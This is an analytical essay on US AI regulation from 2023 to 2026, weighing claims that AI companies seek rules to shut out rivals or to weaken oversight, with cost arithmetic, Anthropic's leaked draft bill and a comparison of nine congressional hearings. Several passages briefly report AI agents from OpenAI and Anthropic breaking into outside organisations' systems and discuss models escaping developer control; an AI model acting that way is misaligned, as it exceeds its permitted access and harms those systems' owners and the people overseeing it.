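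Among the public, talk of catastrophe does not seem to push other worries out. In survey experiments with about 10,800 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat and others headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about the immediate harms, which still concerned them more. The experiments answer Venkatasubramanian only in part, however, because a committee has limited time for hearings and must choose among topics even if its members worry about all of them.

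Evidence from October 2026 is mixed on whether concern about extinction leads governments to neglect present harms. In the week that the Super Intelligence Force met, when the argument about extinction was at its height, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT is already harming minors. By then the Future of Life Institute had found allies among labour unions for a declaration that also demanded accountability from AI companies. But the report that the task force commissioned is to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of the models. Its listed subjects do not include bias, privacy or work, which Raji and Venkatasubramanian feared Congress would neglect.

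## The charge that AI companies want rules to shut out rivals

No philanthropist pays Dario Amodei or Sam Altman to warn about AI, so critics usually explain warnings from AI companies by saying their leaders want rules that only large companies can afford. Economists have known for decades that firms can profit from such rules. Whether a given AI proposal would have that effect depends mostly on who has to comply. The companies are also accused of the opposite, using their influence to block or weaken rules, and evidence for one accusation is often evidence against the other.

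### How a safety rule can favour large firms

A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a dominant firm gains when the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost.

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to hire an outside auditor and employ a compliance team, which together cost $5 million a year regardless of the developer's size. A large developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it on compliance. A startup with $20 million in revenue spends 25%. If both would otherwise have a 20% profit margin, the large developer still makes almost $2 billion, while the startup's $4 million profit becomes a $1 million loss.

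The large developer is worse off too, unless it wins enough customers from startups that close. At a profit of 20 cents on the dollar, it needs $25 million in new sales to recover the $5 million. One closure would not bring in that much, but two would if all their customers switched to the large developer. The developer can also lose a customer when a startup closes, because many startups build products on a large developer's model and pay for each use. If this startup paid $6 million a year in fees, its closure would cost the large developer another $1.2 million in profit. A developer with many startup customers therefore has less to gain from driving startups out of business than its critics tend to assume.

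Thresholds affect which companies pay. The table adds a newcomer with the same $20 million in revenue as the startup, but with enough money from investors to train a model as big as the large developer's. "Compute" is the amount of calculation used in training.

| Cost as a share of revenue | Rule covers everyone | Only revenue above $500 million | Only compute above a set limit | Only firms above both |
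|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer, $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Newcomer training a frontier model, $20 million | 25% | 0 | 25% | 0 |
| Startup with small custom models, $20 million | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A compute threshold exempts the startup but not the newcomer, who is the more serious competitor. A large developer that wanted to hold back rivals would therefore prefer a compute threshold to a revenue threshold. The 25% figure makes the newcomer's burden look heavier than it is, though. If the newcomer spends $200 million on training, the rule adds 2.5% to that cost.

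Compute thresholds also become less accurate over time. If the price of compute halves every year, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $12.5 million in three years, and companies far from the frontier will start to cross the threshold. A developer that finds a more efficient way to train can build a dangerous model without reaching it.

Licences can protect established firms even when applying is cheap, because the authority can refuse an applicant or take a year to answer. Somebody also has to define adequate testing, and the obvious people to ask are the companies that already do the most. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (July 2026) noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while startups and open-source developers did not.

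A law requiring every developer to be able to shut down its model would create a further problem for those who publish their models for anyone to download. A company that runs its models on its own servers could comply, but nobody can recall a downloaded copy. This is true whatever the developer's size, so a revenue threshold would exempt small open-source developers but not large ones.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

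The economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) why self-interested and high-minded people often support the same rule. Baptists in the American South wanted a law against Sunday liquor sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, wanted the same law because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups did not need to meet or like each other to support the same law. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could repeat in public, and the bootleggers could support the politicians more quietly.

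The rule may still be good on Yandle's account, since closing the shops on Sunday may well reduce drinking. But the rule's two groups of supporters care about different details. People who want less drinking, unlike bootleggers, would also be happy to see the police chase illegal sellers. A suspicious legislator should therefore look for parts of a rule that help a supporter's business but do nothing for the rule's stated purpose.

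The American air pollution law of 1977 is a well-known example. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler showed in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) how it led regulators to require new power plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if the plants burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air. Requiring scrubbers at every new plant served producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, who wanted to stop power companies from switching to cleaner western coal. Switching would often have been a cheaper way to cut pollution.

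The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's idea to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He cast sincere safety advocates as the Baptists and chief executives who would gain from a government-approved cartel as the bootleggers. He added that anyone who earns a salary or grants from spreading alarm is probably a bootlegger too. Andreessen also has a financial interest, because his firm invests in startups that would pay for the rules. His position resembles that of the legal liquor sellers in Yandle's story, who had as much at stake in the Sunday law as the bootleggers did.

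### From Altman's licences to Sacks's post

Andreessen wrote weeks after Altman urged a Senate panel to require licenses for the most capable models. Others soon made similar accusations. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture through lobbying. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies encouraged fear that AI could cause human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Meta gave its own models away, and Ng ran a fund that backs AI startups.

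Altman answered that rules should apply only above a capability threshold, leaving startups and open-source models alone. This would have protected most small firms, but that kind of threshold covers the newcomer in the table, and a licence could have kept that newcomer out entirely. Congress passed no licensing law, so nobody found out how high OpenAI would have wanted the threshold.

Pietsch reported that Sacks's "fear-mongering" post of October 2025 was a reply to a post by Anthropic's Jack Clark. Clark had just published an essay about being both afraid of the technology and optimistic about it. The essay proposed no bill, so Sacks was criticising the fear itself and the use that state legislatures might make of it.

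Amodei answered Sacks at greater length than Clark had, in a statement a week later. He wrote that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers and that harming them would make no sense for the company. He also pointed to SB 53, the California law on frontier models that Anthropic had endorsed that September, which places its heaviest requirements only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

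Readers have to take Amodei's word for the first half of the reply, his account of the company's interests, although the worked example suggests that it is plausible. They can check the second half by reading the statute. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to firms above both a revenue and a compute threshold, as in the last column of the table, so they cost Anthropic money but cost a startup nothing. A company trying to put startups out of business would be unlikely to choose that law.

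Sacks could reply that legislatures can lower a threshold later, and that a startup selling in fifty states may one day have to study fifty laws just to learn that it is exempt. Both are reasonable worries about state regulation, but they are weaker support for the claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for a regulatory frenzy in the states. Idaho was debating software for bail decisions in 2019, and Colorado was regulating insurers' algorithms in 2021, the year Anthropic was founded. Most state AI bills since then have concerned subjects such as deepfakes and discrimination, which were never the main focus of the company's campaign.

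In August 2026 Sacks restated the complaint, saying that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, answered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. But an industry can thrive while its rules keep newcomers out, as the airlines did when the Civil Aeronautics Board shielded them from new competitors, so Kahn's answer does not refute Sacks's point about competition.

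Sacks repeated the charge against Amodei's legislative outline of November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed risk assessments, audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the pace of frontier AI development. According to VandeHei and Allen, Sacks again objected to the fixed cost for small custom models.

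Sacks is right about the arithmetic. If an audit costs $100,000 per model, a business with 50 small custom models would pay $5 million, while a laboratory with one family of models might pay for one audit. But his objection holds only if the rule covers those 50 models. Amodei presents the outline as frontier legislation, and a compute threshold of the kind in the table would exempt nearly all of the small models. Safety advocates who worry about small models would object to that exemption, so Sacks's criticism applies more to their position than to a law confined to the frontier.

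Sacks's fixed-cost argument also doesn't fit one of Amodei's proposals well. Under that proposal, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. This would slow the leading companies most, because their models already do a large share of their research, and it wouldn't slow a startup that doesn't use its own models that way. But the wait could still help Anthropic against a close rival. If Anthropic is two months ahead and both companies must wait, it stays two months ahead with less risk that the rival will overtake it.

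### How senators answered the companies in September 2026

Amodei's first call for a slower pace, on 12 September 2026, led to a discussion of antitrust law. Competitors who agree to slow down are restricting output, which antitrust law usually forbids even when the motive is public safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that argued its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from shoddy buildings. AI companies that wanted to agree on a slower pace would therefore have reason to seek an exemption or a law that imposes the pace on everyone.

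On 15 September Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, attacked the idea of an antitrust exemption for AI companies at a Judiciary Committee hearing with the FBI director. According to the Politico item that Mark (2026) reposted in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*, Cruz said the chief executives were asking for control of the government "so we can lock in our monopoly status", and that if they were about to destroy the world, they should stop. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said he would never consent to exemptions that let three or four of the most powerful companies in history "collude together".

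Cruz and Hawley shared the suspicion but wanted different remedies. Cruz had led the 2025 attempt to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Hawley had proposed a licensing system for advanced AI with Senator Richard Blumenthal in 2023 and had opened an investigation into OpenAI the week before the hearing. If the suspicion had changed either senator's position, it should have moved both in the same direction, but each cited the companies' greed to support a position he already held.

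Other Republicans had other reasons for doing little. According to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), Senator Rick Scott of Florida pointed out that Congress could not even pass a budget and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Scott doubted Congress's ability to act, and he could still doubt it even if the companies were sincere.

House Republicans were just as divided. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026) quoted six of them. Two questioned the companies' motives. Brad Knott of North Carolina was "very skeptical" of big businesses that use big government against competitors, and Troy Downing of Montana thought there was "something else going on". Ralph Norman of South Carolina called the subject too complex. Jimmy Patronis of Florida said Congress lacked the expertise, but he also wanted AI to have a kill switch. Jay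 Obernolte of California, who chairs the House AI task force, and Mike Lawler of New York wanted legislation soon.

Obernolte and Lawler had heard the same accusations as their colleagues and still wanted to act. Recent incidents gave them a reason that didn't depend on trusting Amodei. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their models had broken into outside organisations, and Obernolte spoke of "warning shots". Accusations against a witness matter much less when legislators can point to actual events. However, the six members who spoke to reporters in one week are not a representative sample of the House, and reporters tend to quote strong opinions.

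Downing argues that any executive who is really frightened could stop the work in their own company, so one who asks the government to do it must want something else. This has been the most popular argument among people who doubt the companies, and Cruz's "stop" is the same argument. It is weaker than it sounds, because if Anthropic stopped alone, its customers would move to OpenAI or Google and the danger would hardly change. A frightened executive could rationally keep building and ask for a rule that binds everyone, just as a fishing company might keep fishing while lobbying for a quota. But a company that only wanted a cartel would make the same request, so a call for rules by itself is weak evidence of either motive.

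### The opposite charge

Many critics think the greater danger is that companies will stop Congress from regulating at all. In 2024 Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues published *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, based on interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts worried most about an absence of regulation, weak regulation, and regulation that overemphasized some goals. Agenda-setting came up as a channel of industry influence in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and the management of information in nine.

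These figures reflect what experts thought companies were doing, not how often it worked, and 17 people chosen for their knowledge of the field may share a point of view. The study also came before Congress considered the ten-year ban on state rules and before most company leaders called for a slowdown. Still, the experts Wei and colleagues asked in 2024 were more concerned about too little regulation than about rules designed to hurt startups.

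Critics already had documents to support this charge. In June 2023 Time published papers showing that OpenAI had urged European officials in 2022 not to treat its general-purpose models as "high-risk" under the European Union's AI Act. This was before Altman asked American senators to require licences. The two positions could be consistent, since the licences were meant for much more powerful models than those OpenAI was then selling. But on that reading the company was asking for strict rules on future products while seeking lighter rules on those that earned its revenue.

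Lobbying has since grown quickly. According to the reports companies must file with Congress, OpenAI's federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Each spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024, though on many subjects besides AI. By April 2026, technology executives had become regular visitors to Capitol Hill, Chalfant (2026) wrote in *Debatable*.

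The filings don't show which charge is right. They list the bills and subjects a company discussed but not which side it took, so $1 million spent asking for an audit rule looks the same as $1 million spent fighting one. They also leave out state lobbying and grants to think tanks. But they weaken the claim that Anthropic is an unusually powerful lobbyist, because the companies with the largest budgets have often opposed strict rules.

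The positions companies took on particular measures are more informative. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier safety law, while Anthropic gave an amended version guarded support. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were pressing the Senate to adopt the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Amodei publicly opposed. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban in July 2025, a defeat for the better-funded side.

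Companies that depend less on selling access to closed models have also argued against restrictions. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a petition in which 1,224 AI workers called for regulation to slow frontier AI development. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which had long published its models for others to use, objected that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions", as Semafor reported. Around the same time, Nvidia and other large technology firms urged policymakers not to ban open-source models, according to SiliconANGLE. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every developer, so it benefits when there are many of them.

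Each of these companies took a position that suits its business. This fits the charge of self-interest, but people also tend to join companies whose strategy they believe in, so each company's convictions can match its commercial interests without anybody lying.

The opponents of regulation have also had some success with the White House. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported in May that wealthy technology executives had persuaded the president to drop an order on AI, although much of his own movement favoured regulation. By Carpenter and Moss's test, this is a stronger candidate for capture than anything Anthropic has achieved in Congress, because an interested group acted and policy moved the way it wanted. An accuser would still need to show that the order served the public and that Trump would have signed it without the executives'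 intervention.

A month later the industry's position had shifted. According to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), the government had imposed export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of OpenAI's latest model, and executives who had donated to Trump's campaign hoping for deregulation now wanted a formal framework. Companies that face unpredictable orders may prefer written rules even if they don't fear human extinction and have no plan to hurt startups. Both Sacks and the safety advocates tend to overlook this motive, which helps explain the bill Anthropic was circulating that autumn.

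### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

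The Commerce Department could not issue the order itself. It would have to persuade a federal court, which would have to decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluator who had examined the model. The court would also have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

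Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluations and override state laws on frontier AI such as SB 53. The FRONTIER Act would set standards for evaluators, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves and let the companies pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators, so with state laws overridden, only Congress could tighten the rules.

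The draft is poor evidence that Anthropic wants to shut out rivals. It proposed cheap audits, no licences for auditors and a regulator that would have to go to court, whereas a company trying to shut out rivals would ask for expensive audits, licensed auditors and a regulator with wide powers to refuse approval. In the worked example, cutting the audit's price from $5 million to $500,000 reduces the startup's cost from 25% of revenue to 2.5%, and the startup stays profitable.

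It is much better evidence for the opposite charge. Hashim thought the draft read like the company's business interests "winning out over its purported safety concerns", but praised its provisions on security, on models that escape containment and on automated AI research. Calvin was "viscerally angry". Both belong to the circle that Trump's allies describe as Anthropic's helpers. Hashim's publication, Transformer, is part of the Tarbell Center, which Crozier's report had placed among the groups that Anthropic's allies support. If they were working for Anthropic, they would have had strong reason not to criticize the draft.

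Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft in a post that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that policymakers had asked to see the company's published framework as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. He said the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, and that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that left state law untouched. He conceded that the risk thresholds, though taken from California law, probably needed another look. He also promised to rewrite the section on state law so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its model.

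Mowshowitz was not satisfied. A first draft sets the starting point for bargaining, so a company that wants a strong law would normally propose a stronger text than it expects to get. Mowshowitz accepted that officials might abuse a power to block models, but thought a model that might cause irreversible harm should be taken down first and argued over in court afterwards. Cimino's explanation and Mowshowitz's are partly compatible. A company already placed under export controls by the government could sincerely fear both a catastrophe and arbitrary officials, and write a bill that reflects its fear of officials.

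The leaked draft offers a rare look at what a company asks for in private. Amodei was publicly calling for democratic governments to help control the pace of AI, but the draft contained no such provision. Cimino said the idea was too new to put into legislative language. Six weeks later, Amodei's November outline included it, along with government power to block training. The change may have come from sincere second thoughts, the backlash or the worsening incidents. Whatever the reason, the accusation had a visible effect on the company. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the promised rewrite within four days of the leak. It is harder to tell whether any legislator came to trust Anthropic less, since members who disliked the draft could support the FRONTIER Act instead.

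### Telling a sincere warning from a self-serving one

Amodei was working on AI risk in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, so Amodei is unlikely to have invented the fear of AI to sell the company's product. But this doesn't show whether someone with the same fear and no shares in Anthropic would recommend the same policies.

When a company restrains only itself, that is better evidence of its motives, since it gains no protection from rivals. VandeHei and Allen, citing Amodei's essay, reported that Anthropic recently postponed releases of its frontier models and delayed the start of training on its next one by six weeks. Anthropic has also begun working with evaluators who have employee-like access. In September the leading laboratories signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to police themselves, which burdened no startup. But companies can also use voluntary promises to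 avoid binding ones, and outsiders cannot easily check whether a company delayed a training run for safety or because it was short of chips.

In the November essay, Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract recruits and sometimes customers, and competitors copy the practices to keep up. If that is right, a company recovers part of what it loses by being cautious. Amodei also says that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or a large part of its lead for the sake of its mission. A committee could ask for the dates and amounts, and for examples in which the company got nothing back.

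A legislator can more easily check what a company wants a rule to cover. Suppose the legislator thinks the company is equally likely to be sincere or to want to burden rivals. If a sincere company would endorse a rule that exempts startups 60% of the time, and one that wants to burden rivals would do so 20% of the time, an endorsement raises the chance that the company is sincere from 50% to 75%. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is evidence of this kind. It is much less useful against the suspicion that a company wants weak rules, because such a company might endorse a mild law to head off a harsher one.

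Legislators can also test companies' motives by changing a proposal and seeing who still supports it. Instead of charging every developer $5 million for an audit, a bill could charge each one 0.05% of its revenue and pay the auditors from the proceeds. The large developer in the worked example would still owe $5 million, but the startup would owe $10,000. A company that wants audits for safety would have no reason to object, while one that wants to burden its rivals would no longer have a reason to support the bill. To test whether a company instead wants lenient oversight, a committee could let the government choose the auditor. This would barely affect an honest developer, but it would prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

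## What the hearing records show

A committee that doubts a witness's motives can ask who pays the witness and what the witness would lose by testifying the other way. In nine hearings between May 2023 and September 2026, members of Congress heard from the head of OpenAI, two founders of Anthropic, several grantees of Open Philanthropy, former insiders and critics of the whole industry. Members brought up money or motives at a few of these hearings, and their targets were companies.

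### Nine hearings compared

The table names the chair because the chair invites the witnesses. "None reported" means published accounts mention no member questioning the funding or motives of a witness or company, though a member may have done so. The last column lists what followed the hearing, whether or not the testimony caused it.

| Hearing | Chair | Witnesses and their employers | Money or motive | What followed |
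|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary subcommittee, 16 May 2023 | Blumenthal (D) | Altman (OpenAI), Montgomery (IBM), Marcus (New York University) | Kennedy (R) asked Altman about pay; Altman said he held no equity | Licensing plan, September 2023; no law |
| House Science, 22 June 2023 | Lucas (R) | Matheny (RAND), Murdick (CSET), an investor, a company head, a Harvard fellow | None reported | Letter doubting AI safety research, December 2023 |
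| Senate Judiciary subcommittee, 25 July 2023 | Blumenthal (D) | Amodei (Anthropic), Bengio and Russell (universities) | Hawley (R) on Big Tech's stakes in AI companies | Same licensing plan |
| Senate Judiciary subcommittee, 17 September 2024 | Blumenthal (D) | Toner (CSET), Saunders (formerly OpenAI), Mitchell (formerly Google), Harris (advocacy group) | None reported | Whistleblower bill, May 2025 |
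| Senate Commerce, 8 May 2025 | Cruz (R) | Altman and executives of AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft | None reported | Ten-year ban on state rules proposed in the House, then dropped |
| House China committee, 25 June 2025 | Moolenaar (R) | Clark (Anthropic), two policy specialists | None reported | Bill against Chinese and Russian models, introduced that day |
| Senate Commerce subcommittee, 10 September 2025 | Cruz (R) | Kratsios (White House) | None reported | Cruz's bill on regulatory waivers, announced that day |
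| Senate Banking, 11 June 2026 | Tim Scott (R) | Myers West (AI Now Institute) and others | None reported | Democrats pressed for a vote on chip exports |
| Senate Homeland Security subcommittee, 30 September 2026 | Hawley (R) | Painter (METR), Hobbhahn (Apollo Research), Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project), Ohm (Georgetown), Gaudette (Dragos) | Hawley on AI companies; none reported on the witnesses | Hawley–Murphy liability bill |

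Open Philanthropy grantees testified at hearings chaired by members of both parties, before and after Politico's 2023 exposé. The two members who brought up money or motives were Republicans, and one, Josh Hawley, has been among the Senate's strongest supporters of AI regulation.

### What senators asked the companies

The best-known question about money in an AI hearing was closer to a compliment than an accusation. On 16 May 2023 Altman urged Senator Blumenthal's subcommittee to create an agency that would license the most capable models. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked whether Altman would be qualified to run such an agency, and Altman replied that he loved his current job. When Kennedy then asked whether he made a lot of money, Altman said he was paid enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI. Kennedy joked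 that Altman needed a lawyer or an agent.

Altman's answer that he held no shares in OpenAI made his warning more credible, since it seemed to leave him little reason to exaggerate. But the answer left out a small indirect interest, disclosed in OpenAI's description of its structure, that he held through a fund of Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run. Personal pay was also the wrong thing to ask about, since a chief executive with no shares can still want the company to win, and a licensing requirement might have helped OpenAI whatever Altman earned.

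Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying at the same table, told the senators that OpenAI had begun with a promise to work free of financial pressure and was now "largely beholden to Microsoft". Later in the hearing he warned of regulatory capture, meaning rules that accomplish little but burden small firms so heavily that only big ones survive. The hearing took place three weeks before Andreessen published the bootlegger argument.

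Hawley also raised capture. He said that agencies usually end up under the control of the interests they are supposed to regulate, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Marcus still wanted an agency, provided that independent scientists had a role in it. Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, took the executive's request more generously. He said he could not recall large corporations coming to the Senate to plead for regulation, treating the request as if it were a statement against interest. All three were reacting to the same request at the same hearing, and none of them concluded that the technology was safe.

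Ten weeks later the same subcommittee heard Amodei and two academics, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal told all three that they had provided "objective, fact-based views" of the dangers, including possible human extinction. He did not distinguish between the professors and Amodei, who heads a company that sells AI.

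In his opening statement, Hawley said that Google, Microsoft and Meta would do well out of AI and that many of them had invested in the companies the hearing was about. He promised to return to the subject and said he had no interest in the corporations' profitability. He also put into the record a Wall Street Journal article on the toll that cleaning up ChatGPT had taken on workers. But his distrust of the companies didn't lead him to doubt the risks of AI. He and Blumenthal had just introduced a bill to let people sue AI companies, and he complained that the Senate talked about Big Tech but never acted.

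The same questions could have been asked about foundation money. Open Philanthropy helped to launch Russell's research centre with a grant of about $5.6 million in 2016 and gave $2.4 million to Bengio's institute in 2017. The opening statements mention neither grant. Blumenthal introduced both men by their degrees, posts and honours, as is customary, and did not mention that they shared a donor. Both had long careers before those grants and were probably among the witnesses least dependent on such funding.

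Amodei's most alarming evidence was also the hardest to check, because senators had no means of repeating the study behind it. He described a six-month study by Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts, which found that AI tools could already fill in some steps of making a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from this, he saw a substantial risk that the tools would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years. He said that Anthropic had briefed government officials, and that all of them had found the results disquieting. The extrapolation was a judgement, so senators had reason to ask about Amodei's commercial interest.

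The testimony probably had little effect on what Blumenthal wanted, because he listed his proposals, including licences for high-risk development and audits by objective third parties, before anyone testified. He and Hawley published a framework along those lines in September 2023, but Congress never voted on it. The witnesses may have changed what the senators talked about. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was meant to be a handful of quotations about extinction, but it became close to a transcript because the subject came up so often.

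### Witnesses whom philanthropists fund

Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) lists the five witnesses who testified before the House Science Committee on 22 June 2023. Two of them, RAND's Jason Matheny and CSET's Dewey Murdick, led institutions with large Open Philanthropy grants. The other three were Shahin Farshchi, a partner at the venture firm Lux Capital; Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which depends on open models; and Rumman Chowdhury, who worked on responsible AI at Harvard.

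That was a good panel according to the theory of biased advice, because members could compare the testimony of two grantees with that of an investor and an open-source company that leaned the other way. But members were poorly placed to know about the grants, since Politico's story on the Open Philanthropy network was still four months away and the House disclosure form did not cover foundation grants. The lack of a reported question about the grants in June 2023 is therefore very weak evidence of whether members would have cared.

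In December 2023, after the hearing, the committee's chair, Frank Lucas, its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and several colleagues wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that was setting up an AI Safety Institute. They questioned its plans to fund outside research without an open competition and complained that findings in the AI safety field were often self-referential. Press reports named RAND as the expected recipient. The letter is one of the clearest examples of members of both parties doubting the field's expertise. Their stated concerns, peer review and competition, are better reasons to discount expert testimony than who funded the experts, because researchers can respond by submitting their work to outside critics.

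The hearing of 17 September 2024 came nearly a year after Politico's story. Blumenthal's subcommittee called four people it described as insiders, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024). One of them, Helen Toner, worked at CSET, had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy, and had sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in November 2023. Her ties to the donors made her an obvious target for opponents, but no account reports that anyone raised them. The two senators who ran the subcommittee, Blumenthal and Hawley, both wanted regulation and had no reason to challenge her on this.

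Former employees are also hard to accuse of capture. William Saunders had left OpenAI and was criticising it, so it made little sense to say he spoke for a paymaster, though an opponent could have suggested a grudge. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written *Stochastic Parrots* and lost her job at Google, came from the camp that distrusts talk of extinction, and David Evan Harris had worked at Meta. All three criticised the companies' secrecy, and a shared donor can't explain agreement among people with such different backgrounds.

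In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers, with Hawley among the co-sponsors. The bill matches what Saunders had asked for. OpenAI employees had been campaigning for the same protection since an open letter in June 2024, so the hearing was one of several efforts to secure it.

### Republican chairs in 2025 and 2026

Once Republicans controlled the Senate, the Commerce Committee under Ted Cruz heard mostly from companies. Its hearing of 8 May 2025, recorded in the committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), was about computing and innovation. The witnesses were Altman, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft. All four companies profit from building more AI. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Cruz blames European regulation for Europe's small share of the world's AI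 startup funding.

Altman's position had changed in the two years since he asked a Democratic chair to require licences. A summary quoted in Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* reports that he called proposals to make developers vet their systems before release "disastrous" for the industry. On whether NIST should set standards, he said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

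If the 2023 testimony was a bid to shut out rivals, it is puzzling that OpenAI did not keep asking for licences. Altman may have changed his mind, or OpenAI may have decided that licences would hurt it more than its competitors. He may also have been telling each chair roughly what the chair wanted to hear. That possibility is the most damaging for a legislator who relies on him, because nobody can learn about the technology from testimony that changes to suit the audience. In 2026 he was calling for limits again, but by then OpenAI's own agents had broken into other companies' systems, which is a good reason to reconsider.

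Within days of the May 2025 hearing, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI rules into a budget bill. The industry's testimony was consistent with the ban, but the idea was already circulating before Altman spoke.

On 25 June 2025 the House committee on competition with China heard testimony from Jack Clark of Anthropic, Mark Beall of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, and Thomas Mahnken, a defence specialist. The senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from *The Matrix* in which humans fight an AI army that has escaped their control (U.S. Congress, 2025). Republicans also took the subject seriously. Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* singles out a question on strategy from Nathaniel Moran of Texas, and calls the hearing an unusual case of Congress discussing real issues about artificial general intelligence. Four months after the hearing, Sacks accused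 Anthropic of fear-mongering in reply to Clark.

Krishnamoorthi also announced a bill to stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian AI models, which he and the chair, John Moolenaar, were introducing that day. It would close a market to some of Anthropic's foreign rivals, and Clark was a witness at the hearing. The bill is the closest thing in these nine hearings to the control over entry that Stigler expected industries to seek. It has an obvious security reason, and the sponsors had written it before Clark spoke, so it isn't evidence of capture. But accusers who look for rules that suit Anthropic usually pass over this one, perhaps because they support the bill.

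Cruz's hearing of 10 September 2025 had one witness, Michael Kratsios, who was President Trump's science adviser and had worked at the AI company Scale AI between government jobs. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI've Got a Plan* (2025), also contains prepared statements from trade bodies, including the Consumer Technology Association, and written questions from Republican and Democratic senators. At the hearing, Cruz announced a bill that would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules. No independent expert testified, so the senators had no opportunity to discount one.

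Industry witnesses can share a funder, just as safety advocates can. On 4 June 2026, a House subcommittee on cybersecurity heard from a Google vice president and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Google helped found the Forum, whose members are large AI developers. The subcommittee also heard from the head of a startup and Matthew Guariglia, a policy analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group.

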